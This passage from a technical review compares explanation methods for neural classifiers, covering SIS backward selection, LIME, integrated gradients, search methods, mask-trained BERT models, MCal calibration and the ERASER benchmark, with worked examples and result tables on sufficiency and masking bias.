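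The search also returns nothing if the fully masked input already reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues regard such a result as a default decision, which is hard to attribute to anything in the particular input.

The search keeps masking features after the output drops below $\tau$ because the output can rise again. In an example with invented figures, a classifier's confidence on the review "Superb and never dull" is 0.92 and the threshold is 0.85. Masking "and" changes nothing. Of the three words left, "dull" is the least harmful to remove, but removing it lowers the confidence to 0.70. Masking "never" then leaves only "superb", and the confidence rises to 0.88. A search that stopped at the first drop below the threshold would return three words, while the complete search returns one.

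Carter and colleagues show the same effect on an image of a handwritten 9, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. The full search finds a set of pixels with a confidence of 0.704 that is smaller than the set left by stopping at the first dip, which has a confidence of 0.700.

With $p$ features, the first round of backward selection takes $p$ runs of the model, the next takes $p - 1$, and so on, for a total of $p(p+1)/2$. That is 10 runs for four features and 20,100 for a text of 200 words. The latter is about 100 times as many as occlusion takes and four times LIME's default of 5,000. Finding $k$ sets takes on the order of $p^2k$ runs. A graphics processor can evaluate all the candidates in a round together, which saves time but not runs.

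### The beer reviews

The text experiment used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's aroma, appearance and palate separately. For each aspect, Carter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes words in order. The network represents each word by an embedding, a list of 100 numbers that it learns during training. The aroma network trained on 70,000 reviews, and its predictions on test reviews had a correlation of 0.76 with the true ratings.

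Carter and colleagues counted a predicted rating of at least 0.85 as a strongly positive decision. They masked a word by replacing its embedding with the average embedding of the vocabulary. To check this choice, they masked 10,000 random words. The prediction hardly changed on average, and it varied slightly less than when they substituted random real words. Deleting the word, or replacing its embedding with zeros or a padding symbol, changed the predictions more.

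IG, LIME and perturbation, which occluded one word at a time, each ranked the words. As in the rebuilding step for SIS, the test then restored words from the top of each ranking until the prediction reached the threshold. The table gives the median share of the text that each method needed, with the maximum for any review in brackets.

| Method | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% (17.3%) | 2.6% (10.6%) | 2.4% (13.7%) |
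| Perturbation | 5.1% (18.3%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 2.8% (11.8%) |
| LIME | 7.2% (84.0%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.0% (57.0%) |
| IG | 7.7% (89.7%) | 3.7% (89.3%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |

In a 200-word review, the median number of words needed for aroma would be about 8 for SIS, 10 for perturbation, 14 for LIME and 15 for IG. So the top-ranked words were usually enough, whichever method ranked them. The large differences are in the worst cases. For at least one review, nine tenths of the text had to be restored in IG's order before the network returned to its decision, while perturbation's order always took less than a fifth.

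The medians are much closer together for appearance and palate than for aroma. One possible reason is that a single word is often enough for appearance and palate, and almost any ranking will put that word near the top. In a larger set of test reviews with positive predictions for appearance, the word "beautiful" was a complete SIS 376 times. The SISs for aroma more often combined several words, such as "smell amazing wonderful", so a search over combinations can improve more on a ranking of individual words.

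Backward selection is better on average, but not in every case. On palate, the maximum for perturbation is lower than the maximum for SIS, so in at least one review perturbation found a smaller sufficient set than backward selection did, with far fewer runs.

Carter and colleagues also tested each ranking at a fixed length, keeping as many of its top words as the SIS for that review contained. The predictions often fell well short of 0.85. If a ranking first reaches the threshold at 15 words and the SIS has 8, its first 8 words must fall short, so the fixed-length test adds little evidence beyond the size of the shortfall.

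They also object that the sets from IG and LIME contain many unimportant words, measuring a word's importance by the drop in the prediction when that word alone is masked. For aroma, the median drop was 0.0112 for words in an SIS, 0.0075 for LIME's words and 0.0068 for IG's. But the perturbation method ranks words by this same measure, so it has the highest median by construction, at 0.0209. The measure also undervalues redundant words. For example, it gives feature 1 of the four-feature model a score of 0, although that feature is an SIS by itself.

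### How much of the gap comes from the set-up

SIS searches for small sets of features that reach a given threshold under a given mask, and the comparison measures the size of sets that reach the same threshold under the same mask. It is therefore unsurprising that SIS came first, since neither IG nor LIME uses the threshold.

Perturbation uses the same mask as SIS and the test, and its scores keep their signs. It scores each word once, with the rest of the review in place, while SIS rescores the remaining words after each removal. For aroma, this difference raises the median share of text needed from 3.9 to 5.1 percent and the maximum from 17.3 to 18.3 percent. Scoring words only once therefore can't explain why LIME and IG sometimes needed more than 80 percent of the text.

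For text, integrated gradients produces a score for each of the 100 numbers in a word's embedding, and these must be combined into one score per word. Carter and colleagues added up the absolute values. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes adding up the scores with their signs instead, and the formula in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does the same. Taking absolute values loses the completeness that signed sums preserve, and it gives a word that lowers the rating the same rank as one that raises it by the same amount.

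A small linear example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network predicts 0.60 when all four words of a review are masked, and unmasking them changes the rating by +0.16, −0.14, +0.13 and +0.11. The full prediction is then 0.86, just above the threshold of 0.85.

| Words restored | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
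| 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The scores in both columns are exact, but the signed ranking needs two words while the absolute ranking needs the whole review. The absolute ranking can also put a nearly neutral word at the top. If two numbers in a word's embedding score +0.20 and −0.19, the word's net effect is only 0.01, but its absolute score is 0.39, higher than any word's in the table.

This may explain why IG occasionally needed almost the entire text, but that is an inference, since Carter and colleagues report no results for signed sums. Two of their findings support it. Backward selection generally began by removing words that counted against the decision, so the reviews did contain such words. Carter and colleagues also prove that if the output is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the first SIS consists of the features with the largest signed contributions. Signed IG ranks the features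 of such a model in the same order, so SIS would have no advantage over it there.

Discarding the sign can make sense for other purposes. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) uses absolute values because it compares IG scores with human explanations that may cover evidence both for and against a label. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) found that unsigned scores were more consistent across languages. They gave multilingual models a sentence in English and in translation, matched the words, and measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. For IG, the correlation was 0.19 when they averaged the signed scores within each word and 0.61 when they used the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which also discards the sign.

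However, that test does not involve masking. An unsigned score could be consistent across languages because it picks out the influential words in both, whether they raise or lower the prediction. A score must distinguish the two to identify which features will lift a prediction above a threshold.

For the beer reviews, LIME estimated its weights from copies of a review with words deleted, while the test replaced words with the average embedding. LIME's ranking therefore reflects the network's response to a different kind of change from the one in the test. Deletion also moves every later word to an earlier position, which can affect a network that processes words in order. Carter and colleagues had found that deletion changed predictions more than their chosen mask did.

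LIME's default settings may have added to the problem. The text version deletes all repetitions of a word together, so they share a single weight. LIME's documentation advises users to switch this off if the classifier uses word order, but Carter and colleagues kept the defaults except for raising the limit on the number of features. A word that matters once but occurs five times could then bring four unnecessary copies into the set. The software also sorts features by absolute weight, and it is unclear from the paper whether Carter and colleagues sorted them again by signed weight. If they did not, LIME had the same disadvantage as IG. These differences could explain LIME's long worst cases, but again no experiment in the paper isolates their effects.

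### The DNA sequences

The DNA experiment provides a check that doesn't depend on masking. A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA and helps control which genes are active. Each one tends to bind to certain short patterns of bases, called motifs, and the JASPAR database catalogues many of these motifs. If a network has learned to recognise binding sites, a good explanation of its prediction should resemble the known motif.

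Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network on each of 422 datasets, one per binding experiment, to classify 101-base sequences as bound or not. They set the threshold separately for each dataset so that only the top 10 percent of predictions qualified. To mask a base, they replaced its code with weights of one quarter each for A, C, G and T, the standard code for an unknown base. Most sequences yielded only one SIS.

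SIS again needed fewer bases than IG to reach the threshold. When IG, LIME and perturbation kept only as many bases as the SIS, their predictions often fell below it. Another variant of IG added bases until their scores summed to the required rise in output, but it often failed too, because completeness applies to the sum over all features and doesn't guarantee the output of any smaller set. In the four-feature model with a threshold of 0.75, for example, IG's first three scores add up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, but those three features produce an output of only 0.6.

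To compare a set of bases $R$ with a motif $M$, Carter and colleagues aligned the two and added up the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, over all positions:

$$\text{Div}(R, M) = \sum_i \sum_j R_i(j)\,\log\frac{R_i(j)}{M_i(j)}.$$

Here $R_i(j)$ and $M_i(j)$ are the probabilities of base $j$ at position $i$. In $R$, a kept base has probability 1, and each base at a masked position has probability one quarter. Each base also has probability one quarter in $M$ at positions outside the motif. Suppose the motif has A with probability 0.91 at some position and each other base with probability 0.03. Keeping an A there adds 0.09 to the divergence, using natural logarithms, while masking the position adds 1.27. Keeping a base outside the motif adds 1.39. A low divergence therefore requires a set of kept bases that covers the motif and contains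 little else.

SIS had significantly lower divergence than every alternative (p ≤ 0.00001). This is better evidence for the method than the word counts, because the search did not use the motifs. The measure penalises longer sets, but IG, LIME and perturbation kept the same number of bases as SIS in this experiment, so length can't explain their higher divergence.

The set-up still put IG at a disadvantage. In the fixed-length comparison, IG's baseline was a vector of zeros, whereas the test used equal weights as the mask, and Carter and colleagues again ranked the bases by absolute score. They also excluded sequences with unknown bases from the data, so the networks never encountered the mask in training. Resemblance to a motif shows that an explanation fits the biology, but it shows faithfulness only if the network also relies on the motif. Carter and colleagues infer this reliance from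 the network's accuracy.

### Sentences chosen by people

People had marked the sentences about each aspect in 994 of the beer reviews, none of which the networks saw in training. Carter and colleagues kept only the sentences marked for aroma, masked the rest and ran the network again. The marked sentences were often not enough for the network's decision, though results varied widely. The prediction stayed at about 0.90 in one review but fell from 0.928 to 0.624 in another, a sufficiency score of 0.30.

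The better a review's marked sentences preserved the prediction, the more of the SIS tended to lie within them (correlation 0.49 across reviews). In the review with the large drop, the network relied on text that people wouldn't associate with aroma. Carter and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned accidental patterns in its training data.

Two networks with similar accuracy can rely on different words. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the aroma ratings, and its predictions correlated with the true ratings almost as well as the LSTM's (0.74 against 0.76). Yet an SIS for one network was typically insufficient for the other. The convolutional network often needed only general praise, such as "delicious", while the LSTM used more combinations that mentioned aroma, so no single human selection of words could closely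 match both.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested human selections more broadly, on six datasets with four types of model, and also found that they were often insufficient. RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, was generally the most accurate of the four, but in five of the six datasets the selections were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. A more accurate model therefore doesn't necessarily rely more on the words that people choose.

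Some failures came from the annotators' selections and others from the model. In one example, the annotators left out the album title *No Way Out*, though the claim was about that album. In another, the text described a man who "sits" on a couch, and the claim described him as "laying" on it. The annotators marked only those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model's confidence dropped to almost nothing when it was given only them.

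A low sufficiency score can also be misleading. For a harmless comment on Wikipedia, the annotators had no personal attack to mark, so the selection was empty. It still had an excellent sufficiency score of 0.03, because the model predicted "no attack" for an empty text as well. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the loss of confidence with the loss on an empty input:

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{f(x) - f(x_S)}{f(x) - f(x_\varnothing)},$$

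where $x_\varnothing$ is the empty input. A value of 1 means that the selection preserves all the confidence, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. The empty selection gets 0.

Confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. On a reading-comprehension dataset, keeping only the human selection lowered RoBERTa's average confidence by 0.15 but made its answers more accurate. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, confidence fell by 0.23 and accuracy also fell clearly. A selection may therefore contain good evidence for the correct answer even if it poorly explains how the model reached its original prediction.

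Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the human selections to see how quickly sufficiency declined. In film reviews and Wikipedia comments it declined slowly, because the selections contained several pieces of evidence that could replace one another, like features 1 and 2 in the four-feature model. The decline was faster in tasks that required comparing a text with a question or claim, because the words depended on each other, like features 3 and 4.

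Agreement with human selections therefore measures plausibility, and a method that reproduced those selections perfectly could still fail the sufficiency test. Conversely, a later paper by Carter, Jain and colleagues, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found image classifiers that were highly confident about patterns that look meaningless to people.

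## BERT text classifiers under an equal computing budget

In the beer-review experiment, backward selection ran the model far more often than LIME or occlusion did, so extra computation may explain part of its lead. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave every method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. LIME's top tokens preserved the prediction better than those of integrated gradients (IG) in all ten sufficiency comparisons in their main table, but trying random sets of tokens beat LIME in nine of the ten. Hase and colleagues also argue that such scores partly reflect the random seed used to train the network, because the test runs the network on masked texts unlike anything in its training data.

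### Six datasets and one budget

The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model that Google pretrained to guess hidden words. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned it on six tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 24 | 85.8% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 120 | 74.2% |
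| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 279 | 89.7% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage correct? | 315 | 69.0% |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment in a clinical trial raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 482 | 58.8% |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 11 | 92.9% |

For each task, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They explained predictions on 500 test inputs per dataset. They measured sufficiency with 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens kept, then averaged the four scores. If the input included a separate question or claim, that part always stayed visible. Scores here are in percentage points, so a sufficiency score of 20 means that confidence fell by 0.20.

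The test hid a token by setting BERT's attention weights on it to zero. These weights control how much each token draws on the others, so the rest of the network does not use the hidden token. The remaining tokens keep their positions.

### Anchors, random search and parallel local search

Hase and colleagues compared LIME and IG with methods that look directly for a good set of tokens.

**Anchors**, a 2018 method from the developers of LIME, looks for a small set of words that usually preserves the predicted class when other words are randomly masked. This is close to the probabilistic definition of sufficiency. It builds the set as follows:

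1. Start from an empty set and form candidates by adding one word.
2. For each candidate, keep its words, mask random selections of the others, and record how often the model returns the original class.
3. Spend more runs on the candidates that are too close to separate, keep the best few, and extend each by another word.
4. Stop when a candidate preserves the class often enough, typically 95 percent of the time.

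**Random search** draws sets of exactly $k$ tokens at random, runs the model on each, and returns the set with the best score.

**Parallel local search** also starts from random sets but then tries to improve them:

1. Draw ten random sets of $k$ tokens and run the model on each.
2. From each set, propose a new one by exchanging a kept token for a hidden one. If the search has already tried that set, continue exchanging tokens until it reaches an untried one.
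3. Run the model on the new set and move there only if the score improves.
4. When each of the ten searches has used 100 runs, return the best set that any of them found.

A search that keeps three features of the four-feature model might start from {1, 2, 3}, where the output is 0.6. Swapping feature 2 for feature 4 gives {1, 3, 4}, which IG's ranking misses, and raises the output to 1.

### Random sets did better than LIME's ranking

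On SNLI, integrated gradients had a sufficiency score of 43.8 (lower is better) and LIME 20.0, while random search scored −1.5 and parallel local search −1.7. Across six datasets, two metrics and two ways of training the models, Hase and colleagues found that parallel local search was best in 21 of 24 comparisons, by up to 17.6 points over the next best method.

But the budget was equal only for a single level of masking. LIME used 996 runs to produce one ranking for all four levels, while the search methods used 1,000 runs at each level. In a further comparison, Hase and colleagues gave the search methods 250 runs per level, which makes the totals equal. The table shows the results for the standard models. "Gradient" ranks tokens by the gradient at the input, which takes a single forward and backward pass.

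| Method | SNLI sufficiency | SNLI comprehensiveness | BoolQ sufficiency | BoolQ comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 59.4 | 7.1 | 30.8 | 2.4 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 82.2 | 2.1 | 52.0 |
| Random search | −1.3 | 86.1 | 0.1 | 49.5 |
| Parallel local search | −1.5 | 87.3 | −0.6 | 54.9 |

Cutting the budget to a quarter hardly changed the search methods' results on SNLI. Across all the datasets, however, it reduced their lead over LIME. Search methods were significantly better in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME was better in 8, mostly on comprehensiveness. A user who needs explanations of several lengths from one budget therefore has some reason to choose LIME, particularly for finding the tokens whose removal most weakens the prediction.

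With the same number of runs, the methods also take different amounts of time. Explaining 500 of the long Evidence Inference texts at one level took up to 2.5 hours with LIME, 5 with parallel local search, 11 with IG and 17 with Anchors.

Random search does so well because it needs to find only one set of tokens that preserves the prediction. A 24-token text has about 2.7 million possible 12-token subsets, and 1,000 random draws cover less than 0.04 percent of them. But if one subset in 200 preserves the prediction, the chance that all 1,000 draws miss is about 0.7 percent. The low scores on SNLI therefore suggest that sufficient sets are fairly common for these models, so finding one is only weak evidence that the model relied on it.

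For the shortest SST-2 sentences, Hase and colleagues could test every set. Ten tokens have only 252 possible halves, so random search also covers nearly all of them. Exhaustive search, random search and parallel local search all scored −0.91, while LIME scored 1.98 and Anchors 3.44. Ordered search, a hybrid method that uses a quarter of its budget to run LIME and then uses LIME's weights to decide which sets to test first, also scored −0.91. LIME's weights can therefore help find good sets even when the top-ranked set isn't the best one.

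Anchors probably did worse because it is designed for a different goal. It accepts a set of words that preserves the predicted class when some of the other words are masked, whereas the test masks all the other words and measures confidence. It also stops adding words once it reaches its target, even if the test allows more.

LIME beat random search in only one of the ten sufficiency comparisons, on Evidence Inference with models that had also trained on masked text (−14.9 against −12.7). Evidence Inference has the longest texts, where a random set of tokens is likely to miss the few phrases that matter. Random search uses each run of the model to judge one set, while LIME combines all its runs to estimate the effect of every token.

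As in the film review, a negative score means that hiding tokens raised the model's confidence, so a search for the lowest score favours sets that leave out contrary evidence. Confidence can't exceed 100 percent, so the score can't fall far below zero when the original confidence is already high. LIME's average score of −16.1 with the standard models on Evidence Inference therefore implies that average confidence on the full texts was at most 83.9 percent. SNLI's scores of about −1.5 may reflect models that were already nearly certain.

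With models trained on masked text, parallel local search scored −20.3 on Evidence Inference and LIME scored −14.9. Lower scores count as better, so parallel local search leads. But if the aim is to reproduce the original confidence, parallel local search missed it by at least 20.3 points on average.

**LIME against IG.** Hase and colleagues added up the signed IG scores within each token's embedding, which preserves completeness. This avoids the disadvantage IG had in the beer-review experiment, where Carter and colleagues added up absolute values. Hase and colleagues also used 498 steps to approximate the integral, more than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, so a poor approximation is unlikely to explain IG's result.

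LIME removed tokens with the same attention mask as the test, while IG's baseline was a text of mask tokens, the symbols that mark hidden words in BERT's pretraining. Covert and Lee's warning that a test favours explanations that remove features the way it does applies here. IG also averages gradients over mixtures of a word's embedding and the mask token's, which correspond to no real text. LIME was the better choice for this test, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead would remain if IG's baseline matched the test's method of removing tokens.

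The search methods try sets of features until one does well on the same score that the test reports, so their success is partly built in, as it was for backward selection. De Cao and colleagues raised a deeper objection in 2020, that being able to drop a feature after the fact doesn't show that the model ignored it. In their example, a model counts whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search would find that a single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", although the model had counted every 8 and every 1.

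Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not searching, and that anyone who wants the features a model used should define "used" precisely and search for features that fit the definition. Their reply is fair, but in making it they concede that a very good sufficiency score identifies only an input on which the model makes the same prediction, not the features it used.

### Why masked text is a problem

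Researchers had long worried that masked inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data. They usually argue that when confidence falls after masking, one can't tell whether the model lost important information or reacted to the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues count at least 15 papers that raise this concern, but they find the argument incomplete. For a particular trained model, the masking clearly caused the change in output. A model that kept its prediction because masked text was familiar would be a different model, trained differently.

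Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people expect to learn from an explanation. Readers of a highlighted text expect to see how the model learned to treat words as evidence. They don't expect the highlighting to depend on the random seed or on the model's prior, the tendencies it has before it learns from the data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation that doesn't meet these expectations "socially misaligned", a term they take from another paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

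They illustrate the point with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Its training data is a dictionary of words that does not include the mask token. To measure how much the word "good" matters, the test replaces it with the mask token and records the change in confidence. The training data does not determine the model's output for that token, so the output depends heavily on the prior and the random seed.

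Suppose, for illustration, that models from two training runs both classify "good" as positive with a confidence of 0.98, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.15. The comprehensiveness of "good" is then 0.08 for the first model and 0.83 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. If the models had also trained on mask tokens, with half of the labels positive, both would give the token about 0.50 and the score would be 0.48 for each, which reflects the proportion of positive words in the data.

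Sufficiency has the same weakness, and its inputs are usually more extreme. When the test keeps 5 percent of a 24-token text, only one or two tokens remain. A search can try hundreds of these unfamiliar inputs and select one that happens to produce high confidence in the right class.

### Five ways to remove a token

A less disruptive way of hiding tokens might reduce the problem. Hase and colleagues compared five:

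| Method | What happens to the token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The rest of the network ignores it, and the other tokens keep their positions |
| Mask token | The symbol from BERT's pretraining takes its place |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its embedding |
| Slicing out | It disappears, and later tokens move up |
| Marginalising | A language model proposes replacements, and the test combines the classifier's predictions over them |

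The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa models on 10,000 examples each from SNLI and SST-2, hid randomly chosen tokens, and measured how far accuracy fell. For most methods, they masked each text in ten random ways and took the majority prediction.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because a text with half its words missing contains less evidence. Hase and colleagues therefore compared standard models with models trained on texts masked in the same way. When both receive the same masked texts, the gap in accuracy shows how much the standard model loses because it wasn't trained on such texts.

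For standard models, they recommend the attention mask or the mask token. Marginalising produces the most natural-looking text, but it was more than ten times slower than the others even with ten proposed replacements per masked text. Using 25, 50 or 100 replacements brought no improvement.

Training the model on masked texts mattered much more than the choice among the five methods. BERT's pretraining doesn't provide enough of this training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that pretraining usually masks only 12 or 15 percent of tokens, while tests of explanations mask anything from none to all of them. Fine-tuning doesn't use the mask token, so the model is also likely to lose its ability to handle it.

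### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on masked texts as well as the originals, which they call counterfactual training. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and randomly chosen tokens hidden, and they give the original and the copy equal weight. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average over the six datasets, and from 85.8 to 85.1 percent on SNLI.

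Masked texts keep their original labels, even when the masking has hidden the words that justified them. For example, "not bad" without "not" looks negative but is still labeled "positive". Trained on many masked texts, the model predicts best by estimating how often each label goes with the visible words. If texts that show only "bad" are positive 20 percent of the time, it should learn to give "positive" a probability of 0.20. Its confidence on a masked text then reflects how strong the remaining evidence is.

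The next table shows the mask-trained models' scores, again with 250 runs per level for the search methods.

| Method | SNLI sufficiency | SNLI comprehensiveness | BoolQ sufficiency | BoolQ comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 63.4 | 5.8 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 27.1 | 75.3 | −1.6 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 16.8 | 82.5 | −1.8 | 27.6 |
| Parallel local search | 15.3 | 84.6 | −2.6 | 32.0 |

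With the full budget, parallel local search on SNLI scored −1.7 for standard models and 14.2 for mask-trained ones. The tokens it selected seemed fully sufficient for the standard models, but keeping only the selected tokens lost a noticeable part of the mask-trained models' confidence. Hase and colleagues conclude that the standard models' scores were inflated, by as much as 24 points in some comparisons.

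The change is plausible for SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate. A few words are seldom enough to settle that relation, and a model trained on fragments can learn to be less certain about them. On BoolQ the sufficiency scores fell instead, from 2.1 to −1.6 for LIME and from 30.8 to 16.4 for the gradient. The question always stayed visible in BoolQ, so a mask-trained model had practised answering from the question and very little of the passage. BoolQ's comprehensiveness scores also fell sharply, which fits this explanation, since removing parts of the passage changed the predictions less.

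The ranking of the methods changed less than their scores. Parallel local search still had the best sufficiency on both datasets, followed by random search and LIME. Mask-trained RoBERTa models gave the same ranking on SNLI, with scores of 9.7, 11.5 and 24.4. Masked training therefore matters more for measuring how much of a prediction the top tokens preserve than for choosing between methods.

Training on random masks is only a partial remedy, and Hase and colleagues don't claim that it removes all influence of the prior and the seed. The models train on random sets of features, while a search selects unusual sets because they produce high confidence. An exact match between training and testing would require training on the sets that the explanation methods choose, which could multiply the number of runs by up to 1,000. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations in the last round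 of training, but the explanations changed as the model did, and the scores sometimes stayed close to those of standard models.

### Correcting the outputs without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and someone who can only query a model through a company's interface cannot do it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes MCal, a correction that needs much less computation. MCal targets missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions towards certain classes when features are missing. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied this bias in image classifiers. In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a classifier detects a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible.

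MCal leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected list is

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ contain the numbers to learn. To fit them, the procedure masks many inputs, runs the frozen network, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the corrected outputs predict the class that the network gave to each unmasked input. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to learn. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local solutions in which the procedure could get stuck. Because the bias grows or shrinks with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

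They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on unmasked data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zero means that the proportions are identical. These are some of the averages that Sridhar and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | Retrained on masked inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | Vision transformer | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
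| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | Boosted decision trees | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |

The measure covers only overall class proportions, so a model that assigned masked inputs to classes at random, in the right proportions, would get a perfect score of zero. The comparison with retraining is also uneven, because MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate while the retrained model handled all rates. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

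Sridhar and colleagues tested the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations on the brain scans by keeping the top five or ten features. Both methods had lower (better) scores on the corrected model. The results appear only in a graph and cover a single dataset, so there is much less evidence for this improvement than for the bias itself.

The sufficiency score could improve even if LIME and SHAP ranked the features exactly as before, because MCal learns to recover the original class from masked inputs and the score improves when the model stays confident in that class on them. One could separate this effect from any improvement in the rankings by scoring the old and new rankings on the same corrected model.

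Hase and colleagues regard the higher sufficiency scores of their mask-trained SNLI models as more trustworthy, while Sridhar and colleagues present lower scores as a sign of better explanations. Both can be right, since standard models may be too confident on some masked inputs and not confident enough on others. Whether the score rises or falls therefore can't by itself show that a repair has worked. The same problem applies to comprehensiveness, which Sridhar and colleagues call sensitivity. They count a fall in it as greater robustness, although a fall usually counts against an explanation.

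Correcting the outputs also can't recover information that the network failed to extract. If two masked scans produce the same logits, their corrected outputs will be identical, even if a tumour is visible in only one of them. Sridhar and colleagues accept that the bias of some kinds of model may be harder to correct this way. The method also needs the logits, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that can supply them, the correction led LIME to give more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in an exam question about a drug's side effects. That makes the explanation medically more plausible, but Sridhar and colleagues say it needs further tests of faithfulness.

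### Is the repaired model still the one to explain?

Suppose a bank has used a standard BERT classifier for a year and wants to explain its past decisions. Retraining the classifier on masked copies produces a new network with different weights, which may rely on different words, as the two beer-aroma networks did. An entirely faithful explanation of the new network could therefore still be wrong about the bank's past decisions.

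Hase and colleagues ask whether to prefer mask-trained models even though they often score worse. They argue that it would be a mistake to choose a standard model because it seems easier to explain, if the difference comes from accidental behaviour on inputs the model never learned to handle. Someone who wants explanations to show what a model learned from data should use a mask-trained model. This is a good reason to train a model with masks before putting it into use, but it doesn't help the bank with decisions the old model has already made.

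*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* extends the same approach by including masking in fine-tuning, so the test measures the model that is actually used. It also adds a statistical check of whether masked inputs still fall outside the model's training distribution. Some tests for image classifiers instead retrain a separate model after removing features, so their results describe the retrained model rather than the original.

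MCal stays closer to the original because it leaves the network's weights unchanged, but the objection still applies. Sridhar and colleagues write that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend the corrected version to replace the original in use. They report that its accuracy on unmasked inputs is comparable, but two equally accurate classifiers can disagree about individual cases. If the bank used the original for decisions and the corrected version only for explanations, it would at least have to check that both gave the same answer on each full input.

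For the bank's past decisions, scores from the original model still correctly describe how that model responds to a particular mask. If the software filled blank fields in some application forms with that same mask, those responses affected real applicants, whether or not the model had learned them from data.

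## The ERASER benchmark and how its scores can be inflated

Hase and colleagues compared explanations by their sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores in the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues. In the original ERASER results, LIME had the best sufficiency score on six of seven datasets, while attention and gradients often did no better than random highlighting. Later work showed that both scores depend heavily on the model as well as on the explanation. Researchers can even build a classifier that scores much better while its predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay almost the same.

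### Seven datasets with human rationales

ERASER puts seven existing datasets into one format that gives every text a label and a rationale marked by people. The BERT comparison also used four of them, Evidence Inference, BoolQ, FEVER and MultiRC, with shorter texts. A fifth, e-SNLI, is SNLI with rationales added. The other two are Movies, a set of film reviews, and CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

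Annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify a label. An explanation that highlights further evidence would then look wrong, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive rationales for at least some of the test texts in Evidence Inference, BoolQ and Movies. Where several people marked the same text, they agreed fairly well, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) ranging from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER.

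The benchmark measures plausibility and faithfulness separately. For plausibility, it checks whether the tokens that people marked rank near the top. For faithfulness, it uses the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, averaged over rationales of several sizes.

DeYoung and colleagues scored tokens in three ways: by LIME, by the gradient at the input, and by the network's attention weights. They did not test integrated gradients (IG). The classifiers used BERT, except on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose texts were too long for it. The table gives the sufficiency scores, where lower is better.

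| Dataset | Average tokens | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movies | 774 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 327 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 303 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
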